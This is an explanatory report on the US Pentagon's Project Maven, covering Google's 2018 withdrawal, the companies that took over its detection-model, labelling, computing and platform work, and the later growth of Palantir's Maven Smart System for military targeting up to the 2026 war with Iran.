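# Who took over Google's Project Maven work, and whether one company's refusal changes military AI

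## Project Maven and Google's departure from it

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme, begun in April 2017, that applies machine learning to military intelligence. Its first task was to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor in September 2017. In June 2018, after months of employee protests, the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and its part of the work ended in March 2019. Maven continued, and other companies took over the work, the best known being Palantir. Whether Google's departure made any difference to the military is harder to determine and depends largely on what Google was doing for the project.

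### More video than anyone could watch

The American drone fleet grew quickly after 2008, and it recorded more video as it grew. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke cite an estimate of 327,000 hours of footage for 2011. The 2017 estimate was about 700,000 hours, or eighty years of continuous viewing, for Central Command alone, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

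Allen (2017), then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, described analysts who watched drone video, counted the cars and people on screen, and typed the totals into PowerPoint or Excel. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone collected, and nobody ever looked at most of the rest. When Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched drone video in Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analysing it, he was told that no one was.

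Hiring could not close a gap of that size, so in October 2016 a Pentagon working group began looking for ways to automate the job. The group toured the leading AI companies and concluded that commercial computer vision, retrained on military footage, would do it. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, was one of the people behind the idea. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The resulting demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

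On 26 April 2017, Work signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which the National Security Archive has published. He ordered the team to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State, and to fit the algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Cukor ran the project day to day under an Air Force general, Jack Shanahan. At a conference that summer, Cukor said the near-term aims were to detect 38 classes of object and let one analyst do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Allen put the cost at about $70 million.

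Cukor also told that audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and the project's backers meant from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Both can be true, since software can help find a target that a human then selects. But in 2018 Google's employees had heard mostly about a programme to help tired analysts, and being asked to work on that is different from being asked to work on targeting.

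### How a detection model works

A detection model is a computer-vision program that finds and labels objects in images or video. It learns to recognize objects, such as a truck seen from above, from labeled examples rather than written rules. To make these examples, people go through a large number of images, draw a box around each object of interest and name it. The model is a neural network, in effect a long list of adjustable numbers that turn an image into labeled boxes. During training, software compares the model's boxes with the human ones and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the model can label footage it was not trained on.

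Allen reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed so many because drone footage varies with altitude, camera angle, resolution and how crowded the scene is, and a model trained on too narrow a sample fails on footage unlike that sample.

Once trained, the model runs on new footage. Maven's early models judged each frame of video separately. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that a model would therefore detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the box around it flickered on and off. The models also drew boxes around everything in sight. The first analysts to try Maven, at a base in Somalia, found it so distracting that they soon stopped using it, though they later came back to it with help from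 a Maven contractor.

The Project Maven team trained its first models on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. In December 2017, it ran them on live video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. This video showed more scrub and fewer buildings than the archive, and animals that were not in the training data. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the models identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in the first days, and about 80 percent after a little over a week, during which the team revised them six times.

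Other accounts give lower figures. Shultz and Clarke put early accuracy at around 50 percent, and Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, says Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time. None of these sources explains how accuracy was measured, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The lower ones still deserve more weight. The 80 percent figure dates from the programme's first month in the field, when its director was giving interviews about its success. Clarke led the special operations forces that were Maven's first customers and was writing in support of the project, so he had little reason to understate its accuracy. Any assessment of whether Google's departure made Maven worse has to start from this low baseline.

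### The layers of the programme

Cukor warned in 2017 that there was no "black box" the government could buy. Maven needed different people to do several kinds of work, which fall into five layers.

Data labelling, the lowest layer of the work, produces the training examples. Government analysts sorted and cleaned the footage, and a commercial labelling company supplied tools and services on the Pentagon's networks. The work was slow. Shultz and Clarke describe fifty or more hard drives in transit around the world at any one time, because the military's archives did not connect to each other.

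The detection models come next, and then the computing power to train and run them. Training takes many graphics processors, chips that do the required arithmetic quickly. Allen judged the Pentagon's ordinary computers practically useless for this, so Maven had to build its own clusters from scratch.

The fourth layer is the platform, the software that collects video, model outputs and other data and displays them to users. At first Maven had no platform of its own. The team fed its detections into whatever system a unit already had, and used Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program, to turn a box on the video into a position on a map. The older systems were a poor fit, and the team, which had first thought it only needed to find the best algorithms, realized it also needed a new interface. Palantir later supplied one, which became the Maven Smart System.

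Finally, a human analyst checks the boxes, corrects the wrong ones and decides what to pass on. In those first trials, the corrections also helped improve the model.

A supplier can leave one of these layers without the others changing, because a model can draw boxes on many platforms and a platform can display the output of many models. Who replaced Google therefore depends on which layers Google was in.

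### What Google supplied

Google Cloud was Cukor's third choice within the company. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor's first choice was DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, and his second was Google Brain, its in-house research group. Neither showed interest, but Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, did.

In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reported a Google spokesperson's statement that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free software library for machine learning, and its APIs let other programs use it. The spokesperson added that the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". If Google had provided nothing more, its exit could hardly have mattered, since anyone can download TensorFlow.

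Internal documents show that Google had a larger role. The Intercept (2019) found from company emails that in October 2017 Google sent aerial images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. The firm's online pieceworkers labelled the images without knowing that the client was Google or that the end user was the military. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes a work timeline in which Google's engineers worked on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects, and on the user interface. Quartz, citing emails obtained by Gizmodo, described a pitch for a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool that would cover a whole city and let users click on a building to see everything associated with it. Cukor wanted much the same thing, which Manson calls a Google Earth for war.

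Google therefore worked on three layers of the project, commissioning labelling, building detection models and starting on a platform. The models got furthest. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The platform seems never to have got much past the early stages, and according to Manson, Cukor looked for another company to build it once it was clear that Google was leaving.

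According to Google's timeline, the Air Force analysts who were to be its main testers would not start until June 2018, six months after Maven had put its first models into the field. Those early models were therefore probably not Google's, which would mean that the Pentagon already had other suppliers of similar models.

### What the contract was worth

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But in a September 2017 email that The Intercept obtained, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, wrote that the total deal was worth $25 to $30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. The rest presumably went to others in the arrangement, since Google worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia firm, rather than contracting with the Pentagon directly.

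Black also expected spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, but Black's wording could equally describe the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme, of which Google would have won some share. Either way, the sales team saw Maven as a way to win larger work. Black tied it to the Pentagon's coming cloud-computing contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". Even if some accounting supports the $9 million figure, it leaves out most of the potential gains that Google gave up.

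### The protest and the exit

Google staff outside Project Maven learned of the project in early 2018, and the press reported it that March. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

On 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud division that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with no follow-on. A week later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) rejected the demand to cancel the contract, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would fulfil its remaining obligations in a way that worked for the customer. The Pentagon thus had nine months' notice, during which Google would keep working on the project.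 The Intercept reported on the day of the announcement that the company had not ruled out all military AI work.

As the contract ran out, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. That company would run some of its workloads on Google's basic cloud computing service, but not on Google's AI services. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, interpreted it as Google hedging on its promise to leave. Google stopped supplying the models and the platform but continued to rent out some of the computing power. By 2026 it had returned to classified military work, agreeing to let the armed forces use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026).

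### Capability or supplier?

Abstention is a company's decision not to supply a capability, or not to supply it on the terms the buyer demands. Google's abstention was mild, since it gave long notice and handed over the work in an orderly way.

The counterfactual impact of Google's departure from Project Maven is the difference between what happened afterwards and what would have happened if Google had stayed. Comparing the programme before and after the departure does not measure this. Even if Maven's models were better in 2020 than in 2018, the departure could still have harmed the programme, because the models might have improved more, or sooner, with Google. Nobody can observe that alternative, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence such as missed deadlines, lost staff and how well the substitutes performed.

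A company is replaceable to the extent that another supplier would do the same work if it refused. The more replaceable the company is, the less its refusal affects what the buyer can do. If it is fully replaceable, the military gets the same tools on the same day from a different supplier.

In 2018 most observers expected Google's refusal to have a limited effect on military AI. Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) wrote in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* that the Defense Department would "hardly abandon" AI if Google bowed out. PBS News Hour named IBM, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors now back in the running. Google's own emails support this expectation, since Black called the original competition a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" and noted that Amazon already had some Maven workloads. The Pentagon put another $100 million into the project a month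 after the Google story broke.

But Cukor, the buyer, had pursued Google because he thought it was the best in the world, and a willing second choice may be slower or worse. Google's refusal may have changed what the military could do, or only who supplied it. The answer may differ between the detection models, which other firms were already making, and the platform, which nobody had yet built in June 2018.

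## Which companies took over Google's part of the work

The Pentagon's Maven contract was with ECS Federal, which stayed, so no company took over the contract itself. Many accounts say that Palantir did, but this is roughly true only of the platform. Google's detection models passed to another company, probably a Seattle start-up called Xnor.ai. Apple later bought that company and ended the work. Microsoft, Amazon and a start-up called Clarifai built newer models.

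### ECS Federal kept the contract

ECS was the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government and pays others, in this case including Google, to do parts of the work. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*, ECS had been Maven's primary support contractor since September 2017, the month Google joined, and later won three AI research contracts that brought in more than $364 million. In a brochure for federal buyers, ECS describes itself as Maven's prime integrator "since inception" and takes credit for fielding hundreds of algorithms.

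The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists the awards that the Maven team and the Army made between September 2018 and February 2020, a period that covers Google's last months on the project and the year after. ECS received three contracts, MORSE Corporation received one, and Carnegie Mellon University received a research agreement. Palantir received no award directly, so any work it did for Maven under these awards was as a subcontractor, as Google's had been.

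This arrangement made Google easier to replace. The Pentagon did not have to find a new company to run the programme, and ECS could hire other subcontractors while Google was still finishing its contract.

### What happened to Google's models

The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in March 2019. Kraus, reviewing Manson's book, writes that another company, which he does not name, maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work.

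The military can keep running a trained detection model without the company that built it, but somebody has to retrain the model as the footage changes. When Google left, the Pentagon therefore had working models but needed other engineers to retrain them.

This account fits a 2019 email in which Kent Walker said an unnamed company would take over from Google and run some of the work on Google's basic cloud service. According to The Intercept, Walker added that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the company and that Google had worked closely with the Defense Department on the transition. He did not say which parts of the work would run on Google's machines or how Google would be paid. When The Intercept asked, a Google spokesperson repeated what the email said.

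At the end of January 2020, The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Apple had ended the Maven work of Xnor.ai, an AI start-up it had just bought. AppleInsider dated the purchase to the same month. GeekWire, summarising the report, added that Xnor.ai had worked on Maven with Clarifai and that Apple had paid about $200 million for the company. Xnor.ai had grown out of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute, and specialised in image recognition that runs on a small device instead of in a data centre. One of its chips could detect people and used so little power that a coin-sized battery would last for decades.

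Xnor.ai matches Kraus's description on every point. It worked on Maven, Apple bought it in early 2020, and Apple then ended the work. Another Maven contractor is unlikely to have had the same history in the same few weeks, but identifying the company as Xnor.ai is still an inference. Kraus doesn't name the company that took over the work, and the GeekWire and AppleInsider reports on Xnor.ai don't mention a handover. GeekWire even says that Palantir "reportedly stepped in to fill the void" after Google.

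Xnor.ai may also have been Walker's unnamed vendor, but this is less certain. Walker's vendor and Kraus's company both took over Google's work as the contract ended. Walker's vendor also rented Google's cloud for the work, as a start-up might well have done. Microsoft and Amazon are very unlikely to have done so, because they sell competing cloud services. Walker may instead have been describing Clarifai, or another small firm whose part in Maven never became public.

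### Why Google's abstention was only partial

Google stopped supplying new work from its engineers when it left Project Maven, but for some months the project kept using models Google had already delivered. Google did not withdraw these models, and may have had no right to. Its subcontract has never appeared in public procurement records, so outsiders cannot check.

The cloud rental matters less to the military than the models do, because the new vendor could have bought basic computing from Amazon or Microsoft the same week. But the rental is relevant to the protesters' demand that Google should not be "in the business of war". A company is still in that business in a small way if it rents out machines for Maven and puts the firm that will use them through its own ethics review.

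Apple's withdrawal appears to have been more complete than Google's. Google announced its exit nine months ahead and helped arrange the handover, whereas Apple ended Xnor.ai's part within weeks of buying the company. Apple declined to discuss the purchase, and its reasons for withdrawing are unknown. GeekWire described the decision as consistent with Apple's focus on commercial products and its concern for privacy. AppleInsider speculated that Apple wanted to leave before the press discovered its connection to the project.

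The company that took on Google's models also withdrew within about ten months, though few people noticed. Kraus does not say whether the Maven team then found a third company to maintain the models, kept using them as they were, or dropped them. By then, ECS was already paying other firms to build new ones.

### The new models: Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon

Most public information about those firms comes from Jack Poulson, a former Google AI researcher who left in 2018 over the company's plan for a censored search engine in China. He later founded Tech Inquiry, which tracks technology companies' government work. In *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, Poulson (2021) used the subaward records in the federal spending database, which most searches miss. Subawards are payments that a prime contractor passes on to its subcontractors, and each record includes a short description of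 the work.

Poulson linked each of three ECS contracts, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche, to Maven through the descriptions of some of its subawards. One subaward under Pavement, for example, paid a small firm $1 million to support "Project Maven's High Altitude and Captured Enemy Material" work. He then added up what every subcontractor had received.

Microsoft came first, receiving $31.6 million between July 2019 and October 2020. It was hired to apply machine learning to drone video from ordinary and infrared cameras, and to automate the analysis of wide-area motion imagery, in which one camera films an area the size of a town. A single payment of $12.4 million in October 2020 was for developing models for drone video.

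Clarifai received $25.2 million between August 2019 and March 2021. Its work included processing drone video and putting the results onto classified networks. It was also to develop facial recognition, analyse satellite images, and build a filter for obscene material in captured files.

Amazon's cloud division received $19.2 million between February and October 2020. Part of the money paid for models to detect, classify and track objects in drone video. Another part paid for forecasting for the COVID-19 response, which was unrelated to Google's work.

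When Forbes published the Microsoft and Amazon figures, press reports rounded them to $30 million and $20 million. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* noted that the two companies' subcontracts do not mention Maven. Poulson had inferred the connection from other subcontracts that do mention it and fall under the same ECS contracts.

The inference is sound, because people who worked on Maven have since described the same suppliers. Manson said in a podcast interview about her book (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026) that American staff helping Ukraine in early 2022 found that the models worked badly with snow and tanks, and called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better ones. Kraus also writes that the two companies were happy to take Google's place.

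It is less clear whether Microsoft and Amazon "took over" from Google, as Data Center Dynamics put it. Their tasks were much the same as Google's, and Microsoft's first payment came four months after Google's contract ended. But neither company was new to the programme. Kraus names Microsoft among the firms that Cukor enlisted at the start, and Amazon already had some Maven workloads when Google won its place.

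Google had expected $15 million over 18 months, while Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon together received $76 million in just under two years for a wider range of work, so their contracts do not look like a like-for-like replacement either. ECS also paid CrowdAI, a start-up, for satellite and video models from December 2018, when Google still had three months of work left, and Northrop Grumman, the arms manufacturer, for video algorithms from January 2020. The Maven team seems to have spread the modelling, including Google's share, over several suppliers as the programme grew.

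A payment also does not show that a model worked or that anyone used it. Rebellion Defense, a start-up backed by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, received $1.3 million under the same contracts, so the subaward records alone would put it among Google's successors. But a later article, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023), noted reports that Rebellion's work on Maven had failed.

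### Palantir and the December 2019 report

The claim about Palantir spread in December 2019, when Business Insider's Becky Peterson reported on the company's part in Maven. One person familiar with the project told Peterson that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video, and that staff there called the project "Tron", after the 1982 film. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) repeated the story the same day.

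The passage that The Next Web quotes from Peterson describes what Palantir was doing and doesn't mention Google's contract or who took it over. The Next Web is also unreliable on the history. It says Greene announced in 2018 that Google would renew the contract, when she announced that it would not. It also says Google "previously held the contract", which leaves out ECS.

Manson told Hendrix that after Google decided not to renew the contract, Cukor flew to see Palantir and asked it to build the user interface he had wanted from Google. Palantir developed a pilot over about six months, in competition with other organisations. According to Kraus, one of these was the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

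The subaward records are consistent with this. ECS paid Palantir $24.2 million in December 2018 for "software licenses", a description that fits an existing Palantir platform much better than custom detection models. Google's contract ended three months later, so the two companies overlapped. Palantir did not have a direct Maven contract until September 2020.

What Palantir took over, then, was mainly something Google had been expected to build, and Palantir brought its own software to the job.

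Peterson's source may still have been right that Palantir was doing some video analysis of its own. But the ECS subawards list no such work, and when models were faulty in 2022, the military phoned Microsoft and Amazon. Someone who heard a second-hand description of a platform that displays drone video with the detections drawn on it could easily mistake it for AI that analyses the video. Poulson, who was working from the subcontracts, called the idea that Palantir had taken over the project from Google "questionable", because Amazon and Microsoft had done so much of the work and outsiders could not tell what they were still doing. The idea has probably lasted because the product that carries the Maven name is Palantir's.

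### Labelling and computing power

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, is the closest thing in the records to a successor for the labelling that Google had commissioned. It received $5.6 million in March 2020 for the infrastructure to draw boxes around objects in drone video. Three months later, Anno.ai, a smaller firm, received $2.85 million to automate parts of the labelling. Nothing connects either payment to Google's data, and Google's separate labelling effort may have stopped when Google left.

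Computing moved towards Amazon. In October 2019 ECS paid GATR Technologies $1.9 million to put a version of Maven's software, including drone video, into a cloud that Poulson identifies as Amazon's service for data classified as secret. In 2020 it paid a subsidiary of SAP, the German software company, to manage Maven applications in Amazon's classified clouds. Amazon's own subawards were for building models, so whatever the military paid to use those clouds was presumably on top of the $19.2 million. Google's computing appears only in Walker's email, and nobody has reported how long the new vendor kept renting it.

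### Gaps in the public record

Poulson's list of subcontractors does not include Google. He said in Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020) that federal procurement records do not mention Google's work under ECS, and that such arrangements are "purposefully obscured". But Google's absence may simply reflect the dates of the three contracts he analysed. The earliest began on 28 September 2018, a year after Google joined, so Google's subcontract probably belonged to an older one.

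Poulson also considered whether Google might have worked through Carahsoft, which resells software from Google and many other companies to the government. Carahsoft received $4.8 million under the ECS contracts, partly for an object-detection algorithm. The description does not identify the algorithm's maker, but the payments began in May 2020, more than a year after Google's exit, so they cannot be for the original work.

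Xnor.ai is also missing from the list of more than thirty firms. If it worked under Clarifai, then Clarifai would have paid it, and a list of ECS's own subcontractors would not include it. Or it may have worked under a contract that Poulson did not cover. The inspector general names an ECS contract called Bronze, which is not among Poulson's three.

Some of the entries he found contain almost no detail. For example, five companies received nearly $10 million between them, and the only description of the work is "examine data and develop algorithms". Microsoft, Clarifai, Amazon, Palantir and ECS did not answer his questions.

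The Pentagon has since deleted the public entries for Pavement, a $142 million contract that included Microsoft's largest known payment. A defence official justified this by citing rules that let agencies withhold contract data on national security grounds, as Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. Tech Inquiry kept a copy of the entries. Maven's budget is classified, and according to Kraus the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the Google controversy.

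The two main kinds of evidence are subaward records and Manson's interviews. The records give dates and amounts, but little information about what the military did with the products. The interviews cover who asked whom for what, but they depend on the memories of people who built Maven and mostly believe in it. The table rates a claim as strong when both kinds of evidence support it.

| Layer | Google's role | Successor | Date | Strength of evidence |
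|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Commissioned labels for its own models | Possibly Scale AI | March 2020 | Weak: a payment for similar work, with no known link to Google's |
| Existing detection models | Built them | An unnamed company, probably Xnor.ai | March 2019 to early 2020 | Fair for the handover, which Kraus reports; the name is an inference |
| New detection models | Would have built more | Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon | From July 2019, August 2019 and February 2020 | Strong that Microsoft and Amazon built models for Maven, fair for Clarifai; weaker that they directly replaced Google |
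| Computing power | Supplied some, and went on renting it to the new vendor | Amazon's classified clouds | From October 2019 | Fair: Poulson infers it from the subaward descriptions |
| Platform | Early work on an interface | Palantir | From December 2018 | Strong: Manson's account to Hendrix and the licence payment agree |

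## What Palantir built for Maven and how far it spread

Google had barely begun work on the platform, which is now the part of Maven that most people in the military use. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System (MSS), started as a better way to display detections. American officers now also use it to plan and order strikes and check the results.

### Why Cukor turned to Palantir

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had lacked good software since the first months of the war in Afghanistan. When US forces moved to seize Kandahar airport after the attacks of September 2001, he had a computer with Google Earth, Microsoft Office and some in-house military programs. Excel tables listed the names of al-Qaeda targets, and PowerPoint diagrams showed who was connected to whom. Kraus writes that none of these tools helped much.

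In 2011 Cukor helped bring Palantir's data platform to US forces in Afghanistan, where it had 250 users within eight weeks. It combined information from many sources, such as fingerprints and weather patterns, that might bear on how the Taliban made its bombs. At one point it showed that US forces had raided the same place at least 20 times.

Cukor already knew Palantir when he needed someone to build the interface he had wanted from Google. He began working with the company on a Maven platform in 2018, and its prototype largely won out over the alternatives, including work at the Johns Hopkins laboratory. Palantir badly needed the work because its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one Maven veteran told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

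In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how MSS could help with targeting. Maven also started training models on satellite photos that year, since satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

### How the system works

The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, so it is a better guide to what the system is meant to do than to how it performs when things go wrong.

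MSS first has to collect data. Central Command's version drew on 179 separate sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The sources can include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many sensors record in their own formats, which are hard to combine. Before MSS, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts made at different terminals. Cukor said in March 2026 that they had spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are surely a rough impression, but they explain why he wanted a platform so much.

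Suppose a drone then films a missile launcher. A detection model finds the launcher in the video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The user can look at the same spot through other sensors without leaving the map.

Next, a human analyst confirms or corrects the label, which can take very little time. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

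If the user selects the launcher as a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. The user then watches the effects through the same drone and satellite feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the whole sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

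Before a planned campaign, staff can also load MSS with sites already listed in intelligence databases, and it helps turn them into a plan of attack. This can happen without recent imagery or a detection model. The quality of the plan then depends on whether the database is accurate, which mattered a great deal on the first day of the Iran war.

### What remains of the drone-video project

The boxes and the analyst who checks them are carried over from the 2017 project, but the models that draw the boxes now handle satellite images as well as drone video. Companies other than Palantir built these computer-vision models. After a reorganisation in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, managed their production for several years, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and ran the system's text-based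 functions.

Almost every step after the analyst's check is new. The task in the 2017 memo was to help analyse video, which didn't require software to rank weapons or transmit an order. Cukor's public assurance that AI would not select targets "any time soon" still holds in the narrow sense that a person clicks on the target. But General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used MSS to help Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Google's employees objected to the possibility of such a system in 2018, when Maven could do little more than draw flickering boxes.

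The newest layer of MSS consists of large language models, supplied through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An analyst can ask a question in ordinary English about the situation on the map and get information or a proposed course of action. Maven Threads works on documents that the user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants supplied with military data, and a third tool lets people who can't program build small functions. Language models also help staff apply the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies, which is slow to do by hand.

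Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. That would be a change from the early models, which judged each frame of video separately. An unnamed official at the agency told her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published test supports either number.

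Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, originally did this work. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude worked with MSS and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

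MSS has also spread beyond targeting. Stanley said in September 2026 that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He has also said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

### Contracts and money spent

Published figures for Palantir's Maven work run from $13 million to $2.3 billion, partly because they measure different things. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be much lower. A budget request is the amount the Pentagon asks Congress for.

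| Date | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to November 2022 | $91.2 million | Stated value of Palantir's own Maven contract | Poulson |
| By May 2023 | $56.1 million | Money paid out on a related AI contract | Poulson |
| May 2023 | $13 million | Stated value of a follow-on contract for MSS | Poulson |
| May 2025 | More than $1 billion | Contract ceiling | CSIS |
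| Fiscal year 2027 | $2.3 billion | Budget request for MSS and a second system | CSIS |

The $56.1 million is the only one of these sums that the Pentagon had paid out, and it may include work outside Maven. The Maven budget is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of the billion-dollar ceiling the Pentagon has used.

Sources also disagree about what that ceiling covers. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, describes it as the ceiling for MSS. CSIS says it applied to Palantir's Maven work in general, and that the Pentagon added MSS to that contract only in autumn 2025. CSIS's account is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

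The $2.3 billion request for 2027 covers both MSS and the Joint Fires Network, another system for managing a battle, and the published total does not show how the Pentagon would divide the money between them. Maven began with about $70 million and a plan to analyse drone video for one campaign, whereas the 2027 money would fund a scheme to connect the sensors and commanders of every service, and those of allies, through shared software. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that scheme.

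On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that MSS become a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A programme of record is a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. That status makes MSS harder to abandon, since ending it would mean cancelling an established programme instead of letting a contract lapse. In the same memo, Feinberg ordered that all oversight of MSS move to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days.

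### The growth in users

A five-year contract in May 2024 was to extend MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). Each of these headquarters runs US operations in a region or a field such as space. A year later, MSS had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, told a conference in September 2026 that it had about 50,000 users in January and had passed 100,000 since the Iran war began.

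Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and the government's figures roughly match this. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 by January 2026 and over 120,000 by September. But having an account doesn't necessarily mean planning strikes. Many of the newer users presumably do logistics or paperwork, and Mazol mentioned the National Guard Bureau among the places now getting the software.

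NATO bought its own version from Palantir in the spring of 2025. All the US armed services, including the Coast Guard, now use Maven.

The Pentagon may struggle more to keep supplying computing power than to find users. Mazol called secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

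### Ukraine and the 20-person cell

MSS first proved useful in the war in Ukraine, which the United States was not officially fighting. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used the system to find Russian forces. It passed the information to the Ukrainians in packages it called "points of interest", because "targets" would have implied that American soldiers were directing the attacks. A package often gave the elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location.

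The software had trouble at first, but by May 2022 the corps was sending the packages frequently, with 70 on some days and 267 on the record day. The packages became more useful once the United States supplied HIMARS, a mobile launcher whose GPS-guided missiles can hit a known position from far away. The daily totals do not show how many of the points Ukraine attacked, or how many were what the analysts thought they were.

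The best-known measure of productivity comes from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using MSS could match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell drew on more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

A hundredfold saving in staff would be extraordinary, and the comparison may overstate it. The 20 people worked in an exercise, where nobody was seriously trying to jam their sensors. The count also presumably leaves out the engineers, labellers and contractors who kept the models and data feeds running elsewhere. The comparison does show that the platform removes a great deal of the clerical work Cukor had complained about.

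Detection accuracy seems to have improved less. Air Force Times cited Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Estimates for the project's early models ranged from under 50 percent to about 80 percent. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether the models got better or worse, but they suggest that the gains in speed came more from the platform than from better computer vision.

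### The war with Iran

The largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Officials said the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

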